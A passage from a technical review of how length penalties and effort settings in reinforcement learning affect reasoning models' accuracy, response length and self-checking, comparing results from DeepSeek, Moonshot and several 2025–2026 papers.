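At the same token price, the problem whose accuracy improves most slowly with added tokens loses the most accuracy. It also gets fewer tokens than the middle problem, although it needs far more. Stopping early earns the most reward here, so a model that does so hasn't necessarily misjudged the difficulty. Reducing the loss to 10 points would require lowering the price to 0.005, at which the best length is about 32,000 tokens. An effort setting applies one price to easy and hard problems alike, which is a reason to use a lower price for hard problems, as ALP does.

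The cap could change this result. At a price of 0.02 and a cap of 0.4, the deduction stops growing at 20,000 tokens. On the slowest problem, stopping at 4,500 tokens adds 0.10 to the solve probability for a deduction of 0.09, a net gain of about 0.01. Reasoning without limit adds 0.50 for a deduction of 0.40, a net gain of 0.10. The model would therefore do better to reason without limit on this problem, but it should still stop at 8,000 tokens on the middle one. How often this matters for the released model depends on the cap, which is unpublished.

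DeepSeek presents the derivation as a local approximation, valid only below the cap. It does not claim that average length must rise linearly with the effort setting, or even rise at every step. The effort instruction may change how the model reasons as well as how long it reasons, generation is partly random, and tasks that use software tools vary in their number of turns. The derivation also assumes that extra reasoning always helps, whereas Caldarella and colleagues found that it can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

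In the last stage of DeepSeek's training, called on-policy distillation, the model writes its own responses and learns to match the word-by-word predictions of more than 40 teacher models. The released model's response to the effort number therefore comes partly from imitating these teachers, not directly from the reward.

The measured lengths depart from a straight line, with most of the increase near the top of the effort scale. Responses at effort 100 were roughly 2.5 times as long as at effort 25, so a straight line would put responses at efforts of 60 to 80 at about 68 to 84% of the maximum length. DeepSeek reports that this range used less than half the tokens of the maximum setting.

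### Accuracy at different effort settings

Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased V4.1-Flash's average accuracy on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%. Two of the tests account for about 70% of this gain. On MathArena Apex, a set of competition problems chosen for their difficulty, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. On a related set, the Apex Shortlist, accuracy rose by 11.5 points. The other six tests gained less than 4 points on average.

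Some of those six tests had little room for improvement. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on the science test GPQA Diamond and by 2.6 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench, although response length at least doubled on every test. On the 2026 AIME, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens and accuracy reached 100%. A user who tried the settings only on tests like GPQA Diamond would conclude that high effort mostly wasted tokens.

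The Apex result fits the prediction about slow problems. The extra 57,000 tokens raised accuracy by 40 points, or about 0.7 points (0.007) per thousand tokens. At a token price of 0.02 per thousand, the penalty for those tokens would, on average, have exceeded the gain in accuracy.

These comparisons start below the public range, where the lowest preset, "low", is an effort of 50. Choosing "low" over "max" should therefore reduce accuracy less than the figures suggest. DeepSeek reports that efforts of 60 to 80 recover most of the accuracy of the maximum setting, and recommends "max" only for the hardest tasks. It reports accuracy and length at each effort, but not how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

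Higher effort raises success less reliably when the model works as a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and revises its work over many turns. Between efforts 25 and 100, the share of tasks solved rose from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a command line. An appendix to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports results on both tests with three scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return their results. Output grew with effort in all six combinations, but in most of them success levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings, although the paper's main text says that performance on software engineering improves without reversals. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) also found a dip on one agentic test, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 80.9% of tasks at "high" and 73.0%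 at "max", though the margins of error overlap.

The scaffold mattered about as much as effort. At effort 100, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the DeepSWE tasks with a scaffold called mini-SWE but 65.5% with another, OpenCode. The OpenCode result is slightly below the model's result with mini-SWE at effort 25.

DeepSeek also describes the agent results as evidence that effort control learned on single responses transfers to long tasks. Transfer is hard to establish here, because DeepSeek reports that it also applied the effort mechanism to agentic tasks during training.

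### A model trained with a reduced length penalty

DeepSeek had already tried a reduced length penalty in a separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant released alongside DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. It trained the standard model under stricter token limits to reduce cost and delay. DeepSeek (2025) recommended the standard model for daily use and noted that Speciale needed more tokens. The table gives accuracy and average output length for both.

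| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 tokens | 96.0%, 23,000 tokens |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5%, 19,000 tokens | 99.2%, 27,000 tokens |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 78.3%, 27,000 tokens | 84.5%, 45,000 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3%, 16,000 tokens | 88.7%, 27,000 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4%, 7,000 tokens | 85.7%, 16,000 tokens |
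| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 25.1%, 21,000 tokens | 30.6%, 35,000 tokens |

Speciale was more accurate than the standard model on all six tests, by 3 to 7 points, and used 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tokens. But the models differed in more than the length penalty. Willison's *DeepSeek-V3.2* quotes DeepSeek as saying it trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. The standard model's training also covered agentic tasks and alignment with human preferences. Some of Speciale's advantage, especially in mathematics, may come from this specialization. The effort results for V4.1-Flash are a cleaner comparison because the weights are the same at every setting.

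In DeepSeek's own tests, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro nearly matched Speciale's score on IMOAnswerBench with much shorter reasoning. It scored 83.3% with 18,000 tokens, while Speciale scored 84.5% with 45,000. Companies divide text into tokens differently, but probably not enough to explain the gap in token counts.

### What other developers have disclosed

Raschka describes two main ways to teach a model effort settings. A developer can vary the length penalty according to the effort instruction during reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did, or train the model on example responses of the desired length for each setting. Developers can also combine the two.

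Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with only a "max" effort setting, promised "low" and "high" later (Kimi, 2026), and then explained the training in a technical report. According to Raschka, the company first estimates a token budget for each training problem. On simple problems with a checkable answer, a response within the budget earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and any response over the budget earns −1. Moonshot trains a max-effort model with a generous budget, then lowers the budget to produce high- and low-effort versions. It does this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then distills the nine resulting models into one.

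This reward doesn't penalize tokens within the budget, but it severely penalizes exceeding it. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem run over, and 90% of the rest are correct. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.14. A quick answer that is right 20% of the time averages 0.20, so training would favor it. The reward's effect therefore depends heavily on how well Moonshot estimates the budgets.

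Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 report warned that training with a fixed token budget can leave a model unable to benefit from longer reasoning. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between training with a budget and training at the usual maximum length. Toggle bases each problem's budget on the lengths of correct attempts and enforces it only once accuracy on that problem passes a threshold. In a test on Kimi K2 Thinking, it cut tokens by 25 to 30% with little change in scores. However, Toggle produces a single model that generally gives shorter responses, with no effort setting for the user to choose.

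Other developers have published only parts of their methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash's predecessor had three reasoning modes, each trained with its own length penalty and context window, but doesn't give the penalty formula. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a token cost that depends on a continuous effort value, and also left out the formula. In its documentation page *Thinking effort*, the company warns that a higher value does not guarantee a longer or more accurate response to any single question, and advises users to compare several responses or average scores.

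Users of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models select effort by putting "low", "medium" or "high" in the instructions, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained those models or the newer GPT-5.6 to respond to these settings. Raschka suspects that it used both methods. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offers an open recipe for similar modes. NVIDIA trained the medium-effort mode of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on responses that gpt-oss had written at medium effort, then refined it with length-based rewards on about 2.5% of the reinforcement learning prompts. This allowed NVIDIA to copy some of the behavior without knowing OpenAI's reward.

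Anthropic and Google also offer effort settings, but neither company's training recipe appears in Raschka's comparison. The comparison covers only models with downloadable weights, which excludes both companies' flagship models, so their absence is only weak evidence that they have published no recipe. Without the training details, an outsider can measure how a setting changes length and accuracy, but can't tell whether a model stops early because of a per-token penalty, a hard budget or imitation of short examples.

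## How accuracy changes with the length a penalty imposes

To isolate a length penalty's effect on accuracy, researchers have to train the same model several times and change only the penalty. Most published studies instead compare a penalized model with the model it started from or with another team's release. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota come closest to isolating the effect in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026. They found that accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length, so a moderate penalty can raise accuracy and a heavier one can lower it.

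### The matched experiment

The experiment used three small models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All three trained on the same set of mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The distilled model also trained on programming in separate runs. Within each setting, every run lasted the same number of steps.

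Nohara and colleagues tested three methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model: Arora and Zanette's relative penalty, ALP, and DRPO, which leaves the reward unchanged but gives shorter correct answers more weight in the update. They ran each at several strengths and added two baselines with no length penalty. For the other two models, they used only ALP and one baseline. Each run produced a model with its own average length and accuracy. They measured accuracy from 64 responses to each problem in three competition sets and 16 to each problem in MATH-500.

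On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with response length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. This happened on all four mathematics tests under all three methods, and on both programming tests. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, where the best ALP run scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

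The other results are less favorable to penalties. Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty matched or slightly beat its best ALP run. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four tests, accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 2024 AIME, the same set of 4-billion-parameter models was most accurate at a moderate length.

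The 5.2-point gap in 2024 is about one and a half problems on a test of 30. Drawing 64 responses reduces the noise from sampling but not from the competition's choice of problems. The 24.7% also comes from the best-scoring of several ALP settings on this test and is compared with a single baseline, so a trainer who had to choose the setting in advance should expect a smaller gain.

Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Heavily penalized runs still did worse when every run had the same computing time, so the cause was not simply that they processed fewer tokens and learned less. The pattern also held when they doubled the test's limit of 32,000 tokens, so long responses did not fail only because they reached the limit. Most responses that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000. Such responses are probably stuck, so part of the decline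 at great lengths may come from attempts that never reach an answer.

### Better majorities, worse single attempts

When reasoning was very long, sample accuracy stopped rising, but modal accuracy usually kept rising. Longer reasoning made the model's most frequent answer correct on more problems, but it also made more individual responses differ from that answer. Nohara and colleagues measure this with "mode leakage", the average share of responses that differ from the most frequent one. They count two programs as the same response if both give the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

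Suppose policy A writes short traces and policy B long ones, and each attempts ten problems many times. Policy A's most frequent answer is right on 7 problems, and 90% of its attempts give that answer. Policy B's is right on 8, but only 75% of its attempts give it. If neither policy ever solves the remaining problems, then

sample accuracy of A = 0.7 × 0.90 = 63%

sample accuracy of B = 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

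Modal accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, while sample accuracy falls by three percentage points. The better policy depends on how many attempts the user can run. In the next table, a problem counts as solved when more than half of the attempts are right.

| Attempts per problem | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 69.4% | 71.7% |
| Very many | 70% | 80% |

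Policy A can't exceed 70% no matter how many attempts are sampled. It is the better choice for a user who takes one answer, while B is better for a user who can run five long attempts.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, leakage on MATH-500 rose steadily with length. In the other two models, it was lowest near the length with the best sample accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths. When traces were very short, answers varied because the model had not settled on one, and its most frequent answer was often wrong. When traces were very long, answers also varied, but the most frequent one was usually right.

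This account partly follows from arithmetic. If the most frequent answer is right more often but single attempts are not, more of the attempts must be ending in other answers. The measurements rule out the possibility that long reasoning draws the model toward wrong answers in general, but they don't explain why answers vary more after long reasoning.

### Stretching the reasoning of a finished model

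The idea that scatter causes the decline comes from an experiment with no length penalty. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made already trained models keep reasoning. Whenever a model would have ended its trace, they inserted the word "Wait" instead. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The entropy of its answers, a measure of scatter, had grown from 0.23 to 2.79 by about 6,100 tokens.

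They explain the rise and fall with a simple model in which answers lie on a line. The answers form a bell curve whose center is a distance d from the right answer, and the reward is another bell curve around the right answer. If V is the sum of the two curves' variances, then

average reward ∝ (1/√V) × exp(−d²/2V)

This is greatest when V = d². With d = 2 and a reward curve of variance 1, the value is 0.14 if the model always gives the same answer. Raising the variance of its answers to 3 increases the value to 0.30, because some answers now land near the right one. At a variance of 15 the value falls to 0.22, because the answers are so spread out that fewer land near the right one. If d is 0, any increase in the variance of the answers lowers the value.

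Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from longer thinking are largely an illusion created by variance in the model's answers. They recommend using the tokens for several independent attempts and taking the majority answer. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, this method raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over ordinary reasoning, while extending a single reasoning trace lowered it by about 12.

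Their model keeps the center of the answers fixed, but training can move it. Nohara and colleagues' modal accuracies suggest that training for longer reasoning moves it toward the right answer. A forced "Wait" also pushes a model past the point where it learned to stop. The 70.3% is therefore weak evidence about a model rewarded in training for using 16,000 tokens well.

Comparing responses that happen to differ in length is weaker evidence still. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) drew several responses to each question and found that, on mathematics tests, the shortest beat a random one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points, while the longest did worse than a random one. But an attempt often becomes long because something went wrong early on. Picking the shortest of several finished responses is therefore useful, but it doesn't follow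 that training a model to write less would make it more accurate.

### Which questions respond to length

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, compared long and short responses to the same question, drawing 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When a model solved a question between 25% and 75% of the time, its accuracy was highest near the average length of its correct responses and fell as responses got shorter or longer than that. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions.

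Of the GSM8K questions that counted as easy for the smallest model, 84% had 64 correct responses out of 64, so accuracy on them could not vary with length. This explains part of the result, but the result still challenges ALP's assumption that a low solve rate calls for more tokens, since extra length may not help with a problem the model can't solve.

These comparisons again use models that were already trained, so He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty proportional to response length. Its responses became shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy often improved on questions that the original model had solved 25 to 50% of the time, barely changed on the hardest questions, and dropped slightly on the easiest. Sorting questions by measured solve rate can produce some of this pattern, because questions that scored low by chance tend to score higher when measured again.

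Under the same deduction, Qwen3-4B's responses shortened at first but then grew again, mainly because wrong ones became longer. He and colleagues suspect that continued pressure to shorten responses damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. Rewarding length instead produced longer responses, but the extra text became increasingly repetitive later in training.

The paper's own method, CARE, sets the direction of the length term separately for each group of rollouts. It sorts the 16 rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. If the shorter half is more accurate, every rollout loses length/6,144, or about 0.16 per thousand tokens. If the longer half is more accurate, every rollout gains that amount, and if the halves tie, length has no effect. The halves tie when every rollout is correct, so CARE avoids the continual pressure to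 shorten rollouts that GRPO otherwise creates on easy problems.

The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

| Model | Original | GRPO, no penalty | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 42.3%, 9,862 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 54.9%, 7,389 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
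| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 58.8%, 8,292 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

CARE beat plain GRPO by 2.6 points on the two smaller models and by 1.0 on the largest. ALP beat it by 1.1 points on the smallest model and by 0.2 on the others. DAST, which also adapts to difficulty, left Qwen3-4B 8.6 points less accurate than the original model.

The tests cut off every response at 16,384 tokens, which favors models that write less. The original Qwen3-4B averaged almost 13,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, so many of its attempts were probably cut off. All the trained models had a limit of 6,144 tokens during training, so comparing CARE with GRPO is fairer than comparing it with the original model, but CARE's shorter responses were still more likely to finish within the test limit.

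An average can also hide losses on questions that need long reasoning. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty that began at 2,048 tokens. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on examples where the model had previously written fewer than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points where it had written 2,048 to 4,095. Average accuracy would have risen on a test made up mostly of examples with short responses.

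### A side-by-side comparison

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare several penalties on the same 7-billion-parameter starting model. Their own method, GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor instead of subtracting from it:

R = correct × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length of the group)

They set α at 0.33. A correct answer of average length then gets a reward of 0.75, while a correct answer half that length gets 0.86 and one twice that length gets 0.60. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length. They chose the largest α for which a correct answer of average length almost never had a negative advantage, and discarded groups in which every answer was correct.

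| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens |
| LC-R1 | 47.9%, 7,548 tokens | 36.3%, 7,960 tokens | 89.1%, 1,546 tokens |
| LASER | 51.7%, 4,931 tokens | 36.7%, 5,048 tokens | 92.4%, 1,580 tokens |
| AdaptThink | 51.5%, 11,070 tokens | 39.3%, 11,678 tokens | 90.6%, 2,011 tokens |
| DLER | 49.5%, 3,272 tokens | 35.6%, 3,288 tokens | 93.2%, 1,650 tokens |
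| GRPO, no penalty | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens |
| GR³ | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |

The four middle rows show models that other teams had released, including LC-R1, which was trained with a bonus for short correct answers. Those teams used their own data and training lengths, so the table can't show that GR³'s formula is better than theirs. In the last two rows, the only ones from Li and colleagues' own training, the penalty raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points and cut tokens by 28 to 65%.

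The accuracy change in the DLER row depends heavily on how it was measured. Li and colleagues found a fall of 2.9 points on the 2024 AIME, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a slight gain.

Li and colleagues also compared different penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 800 training steps. Two of the penalties each lowered accuracy substantially on one test but barely changed it on another, so evaluating on a single test could miss the loss. Cutting responses off at 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 41.0% with plain GRPO to 32.5%, but on MATH500 only from 87.2% to 86.5%. Arora and Zanette's relative penalty, with α at 0.2, lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 60.5%, while accuracy on the AIME was 41.3%.

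### Do penalties improve accuracy or trade it away?

The best evidence for an improvement comes from comparisons in which the same team trained the same model with and without a penalty. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 5.2 points on the 2024 AIME from ALP, Qwen3-4B gained 2.6 on average from CARE, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 on the 2024 AIME from GR³. These gains are plausible because nothing in ordinary training keeps responses at the length where accuracy is highest. Responses keep getting longer even on questions the model has already mastered, which Tang and colleagues call "length inertia". If they have grown past the most accurate length, a moderate penalty brings them back toward it.

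As a second reason, Li and colleagues suggest that a long trace spreads the reward over many tokens that contributed little, while a shorter one concentrates it on the decisive steps. They don't test this directly. When they weakened GR³'s penalty, accuracy improved and then levelled off, with no clear peak. GR³ did not improve accuracy on every benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, it scored 41.6%, compared with 42.4% for plain GRPO.

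The argument that length penalties reduce accuracy is that they reward a model for stopping even when more tokens would help. Arora and Zanette found this tradeoff on their training problems, where each reduction in the penalty raised accuracy but saved fewer tokens. Nohara and colleagues found it on the 2025 AIME. They also found that on tests where single-attempt accuracy peaked at a particular penalty, that penalty often reduced the number of problems on which the model's most frequent answer was right.

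Accuracy can fall sharply when a penalty shortens a trace that has few unnecessary tokens. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model answered GSM8K questions in an average of 78 tokens with 53.9% accuracy. After 50 training steps with a deduction of 0.005 per token, it averaged 29 tokens and 35.6% accuracy. This is an extreme case, because the deduction equals 5 per thousand tokens, a hundred times the 0.05 in the earlier examples. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports a milder case. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, scored 60.0% on the 2025 AIME, while a version trained with a length penalty scored 51.3% and used only 15% fewer tokens.

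The two cases are compatible if accuracy peaks at some response length, because the effect of a penalty then depends on whether the unpenalized model's responses are longer or shorter than that. When small models give a single answer to a moderately difficult problem, their responses are often longer than the peak length, so a penalty can raise accuracy. On the hardest problems, their responses mostly seem to be shorter than the peak length, so any further shortening lowers accuracy.

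### From small models to frontier models

All the experiments with a matched design used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Two studies predict that the best length falls as models improve. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 families, larger models settled on shorter reasoning for the same task. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the same trend from a theory that more capable models cover more of a task in each step. If so, a frontier model would waste more tokens than a small one on a grade-school problem. But people also give frontier models harder problems, which raises the best length.

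Greater reliability could also move the peak to longer traces. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of making sound reasoning go wrong in each thousand tokens. After 12,000 tokens, 78% of attempts are still sound, compared with 98% if the chance is 0.2%. A more reliable model risks less by continuing, so the scatter that Nohara and colleagues found in small models may be much weaker in large ones, though none of these studies measured it in large models.

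Results from large models fit this possibility, though none isolates the penalty. DeepSeek reported that its length constraint had limited V3.2's performance. Speciale, the variant trained with a reduced penalty, had a rating of 2,701 on the programming site Codeforces, compared with 2,386 for the standard model. However, it used 77,000 tokens per problem instead of 42,000 and had different training data. V4.1-Flash also kept improving on the hardest mathematics as its effort setting rose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that training a model with a linear length penalty and an effort setting extended the range of budgets over which more reasoning helped on software tasks. It compares the model with its state before reinforcement learning, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

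Partway through training Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct trace for each problem, removed the parts that the model classified as redundant, and retrained the base model on the shortened traces. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.1% on the 2026 AIME and from 59.3% to 63.8% on the harder IMOAnswerBench. Much of the original length was evidently unnecessary, although the retraining also cleared accumulated numerical errors, which may have contributed to the gains.

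Tang and colleagues later trained the model to work under three token limits. With the 16,000-token limit, it scored 90.8% on the 2026 AIME, close to the 91.4% it reached in its longest mode. With the 4,000-token limit, it scored 68.8%, and its accuracy on IMOAnswerBench was 54.1% instead of 72.7%. The longest mode scored slightly below the model from the previous stage, which had reached 93.2% on the 2026 AIME. They attribute this drop partly to a shortage of very long training examples and partly to interference from the two shorter modes.

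## What length penalties do to self-checking

A length penalty can easily train a model to stop checking its work. Most checks come late in a trace, after the model already has an answer, and few of them change it. Skipping them therefore saves tokens on every problem and reduces accuracy on only a few.

### When a check is worth its tokens

Suppose a check takes c thousand tokens. Let q be its net probability of turning a wrong answer right, which is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer minus the chance that it spoils a right one. If the penalty applies to every token, the check raises the average reward only if

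q > c × token price

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the length penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens. On an easy problem where the model's first answer is right 98% of the time, a 500-token check that corrects half the errors raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.01 but adds a penalty of 0.025, so training favors dropping the check. On a hard problem where the first answer is right 40% of the time, a 2,000-token check that corrects a quarter of the errors raises that probability by 0.15 and adds a penalty of 0.10, so training favors keeping it.

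The hard problem keeps its check only because the check works fairly well. If it caught a tenth of the errors, q would be 0.06 and the length penalty would remove this check too. So checks don't necessarily help most on the problems where the first answer is most often wrong. Checks this weak may be common. *Re²* (2026) found that most wrong responses had already gone astray in their first fifth, meaning that continuing from that point succeeded much less often than starting again.

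A right-or-wrong reward also gives no credit for the confidence gained when a check confirms an answer. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a check agrees with 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the check agrees, the chance rises to about 93%, but the reward stays the same.

### What checks add in practice

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often checks change an answer. They used another model to find every line that gave a candidate answer in the traces of eight reasoning models (7 to 685 billion parameters) on five mathematics tests. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next ended by confirming the earlier answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of these passages turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy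 by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a first answer. Dividing the loss in accuracy by the number of tokens saved, in thousands, gives the length penalty per thousand tokens at which the penalty on all the later text would equal the accuracy it adds.

| Test | Full trace | Stopped at first answer | Break-even price per thousand tokens |
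|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.4%, 5,755 tokens | 94.4%, 2,912 tokens | 0.011 |
| AMC | 93.0%, 13,279 tokens | 90.0%, 8,432 tokens | 0.006 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2%, 14,633 tokens | 76.9%, 10,479 tokens | 0.008 |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1%, 18,962 tokens | 77.9%, 13,517 tokens | 0.008 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8%, 22,998 tokens | 65.0%, 17,664 tokens | 0.011 |

At a length penalty of 0.05, the penalty on self-checking text would be several times the reward it brings, even on the hardest tests. But the text still adds three to six points of accuracy, which would be a large loss on MATH500, where the model makes few mistakes.

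These figures are averages over all the checks in a trace, and some checks help more than others. When a classifier picked out questions likely to benefit and let the model continue to a third answer on them, accuracy on MATH500 recovered by 1.6 points for 681 more tokens. Those extra tokens break even at a length penalty of about 0.023 per 1,000 tokens, twice the average. The detector may also have stopped some traces at an intermediate result, which would make the later text look more useful than it was.

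Training on traces that contain checks may also improve a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary language models to imitate correct traces cut off after the first, second, and up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping total training tokens equal. Training on traces with six answers gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and corrections for only 0.3. Imitating another model's traces is different from reinforcement learning, so a length penalty may not cause the same loss of accuracy.

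### How researchers count checks

The easiest way to measure self-checking is to count marker words such as "wait", but the results depend on which words are counted. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) counted "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". Liu and colleagues counted seven words and phrases in their LASER experiments, including "recheck", "wait" and "however". The check in the opening example, "Check: 24 × 17 = 240 + 168 = 408", contains one word from the first list and none from the second. Both lists also count words that can mark ordinary contrasts, such as "but" and "however", and a model can stop writing "wait" without checking any less.

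Another method is to have a model label each step by its purpose. Li, Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort sentences into eight categories, including verification, in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025). Its labels matched human ones on 86% of sentences. Smaller classifiers make more mistakes. Chen, Zhou and Hu used one to label passages in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), and it scored 0.72 on new mathematics problems, on a scale where 1 means no missed or false labels. Even a correct label doesn't show whether the step caught an error.

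Researchers can also count the text after the first answer, as Kang and colleagues did. This count misses checks of intermediate steps and includes passages that only restate the result. The first answer can also be hard to find. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate it, which chose exactly the right sentence in 66.4% of 500 test cases, though most of its misses were close.

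*Correct, Concise and Complete* counts how often a model repeats the correct answer. In one example, Qwen3-8B checked its answer of 116 seven more times. A version trained with one of the paper's methods checked it three times, and a version trained with another didn't check it at all. The paper calls these checks unnecessary, but that judgment depends on already knowing that 116 is correct.

A high share of checks that confirm the model's earlier work doesn't prove that the checking is wasteful either. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that 22 to 35% of reasoning models' self-corrections began with a suspicion rather than a visible error. Many of these suspicions are unfounded, but some errors never produce a visible contradiction, and a model that waited for one would miss them.

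### APR: charging for text after the answer

An early method aimed at checking was LC-R1, from *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which adds a reward for stopping once the model has derived the correct answer. APR, short for Anchor-based Process Reward, leaves everything before the answer free:

R = correct × (1 − β × tokens after the final answer first appears)

Chang and colleagues set β at 0.2 per thousand tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Both are far above the break-even values for Qwen3-8B. They justify these settings with the finding that the smaller model's first answer on MATH500 was also its final answer in 96% of traces.

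The formula doesn't penalize a check that replaces a wrong answer with the right one, because the check comes before the final answer first appears. Suppose the first answer is right 10% of the time and β is 0.2. The penalty for a 2,000-token check is 0.4 when it confirms a right answer, or 0.04 on average, so the check raises the average reward if it corrects more than 4% of attempts. If the first answer is right 95% of the time, the average penalty is 0.38, and no check of that length can raise the average reward, because only 5% of attempts need correcting.

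APR shortened the smaller model's responses by 52.8% and the larger one's by 56.7%. The reported accuracy gains of 16.3% and 11.5% are relative and amount to about 7 and 6 percentage points, averaged over five mathematics tests. Much of the gain probably comes from the evaluation's limit of 8,192 tokens, which cut off many of the original models' attempts. On the 2024 AIME, APR raised the smaller model's accuracy from 19.2% to 29.0%, but Liu and colleagues measured 28.9% for the same original model with a higher token limit. On MATH500, where the limit mattered much less, the smaller model's accuracy went from 85.1% to 84.7%.

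The larger model may have lost accuracy on hard problems. With APR it scored 44.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 37.7% for the original model under the same token limit, but Liu and colleagues measured 53.1% for the original with a higher limit. The APR model used only 3,051 tokens on average, so a higher limit probably wouldn't have helped it much. *DLER*'s released models, which were trained with plain truncation, were more accurate than APR's in the same tests, and their responses were nearly as short.

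### ARLCP: charging for marker words

ARLCP, which Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, presented at ICLR 2026, splits the penalty between marker words and length:

R = correct × (1 − α₁ × σ(z for marker words) − α₂ × σ(z for length))

As in Arora and Zanette's formula, z compares a response with the other correct responses to the same problem. The weights on marker words and length add up to 0.2. The weight on marker words, α₁, is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 marker words, 0.10 for up to 80 and 0.15 for more than 80. Yu and colleagues say this permits more extensive reasoning on complex problems. The length term does become more lenient as the number of marker words grows, but the marker-word term becomes stricter.

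ARLCP shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 53.1% and raised its average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 5.8 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 35.0% and 2.7 points. The smaller model was also trained with parts of the penalty removed.

| Penalty | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
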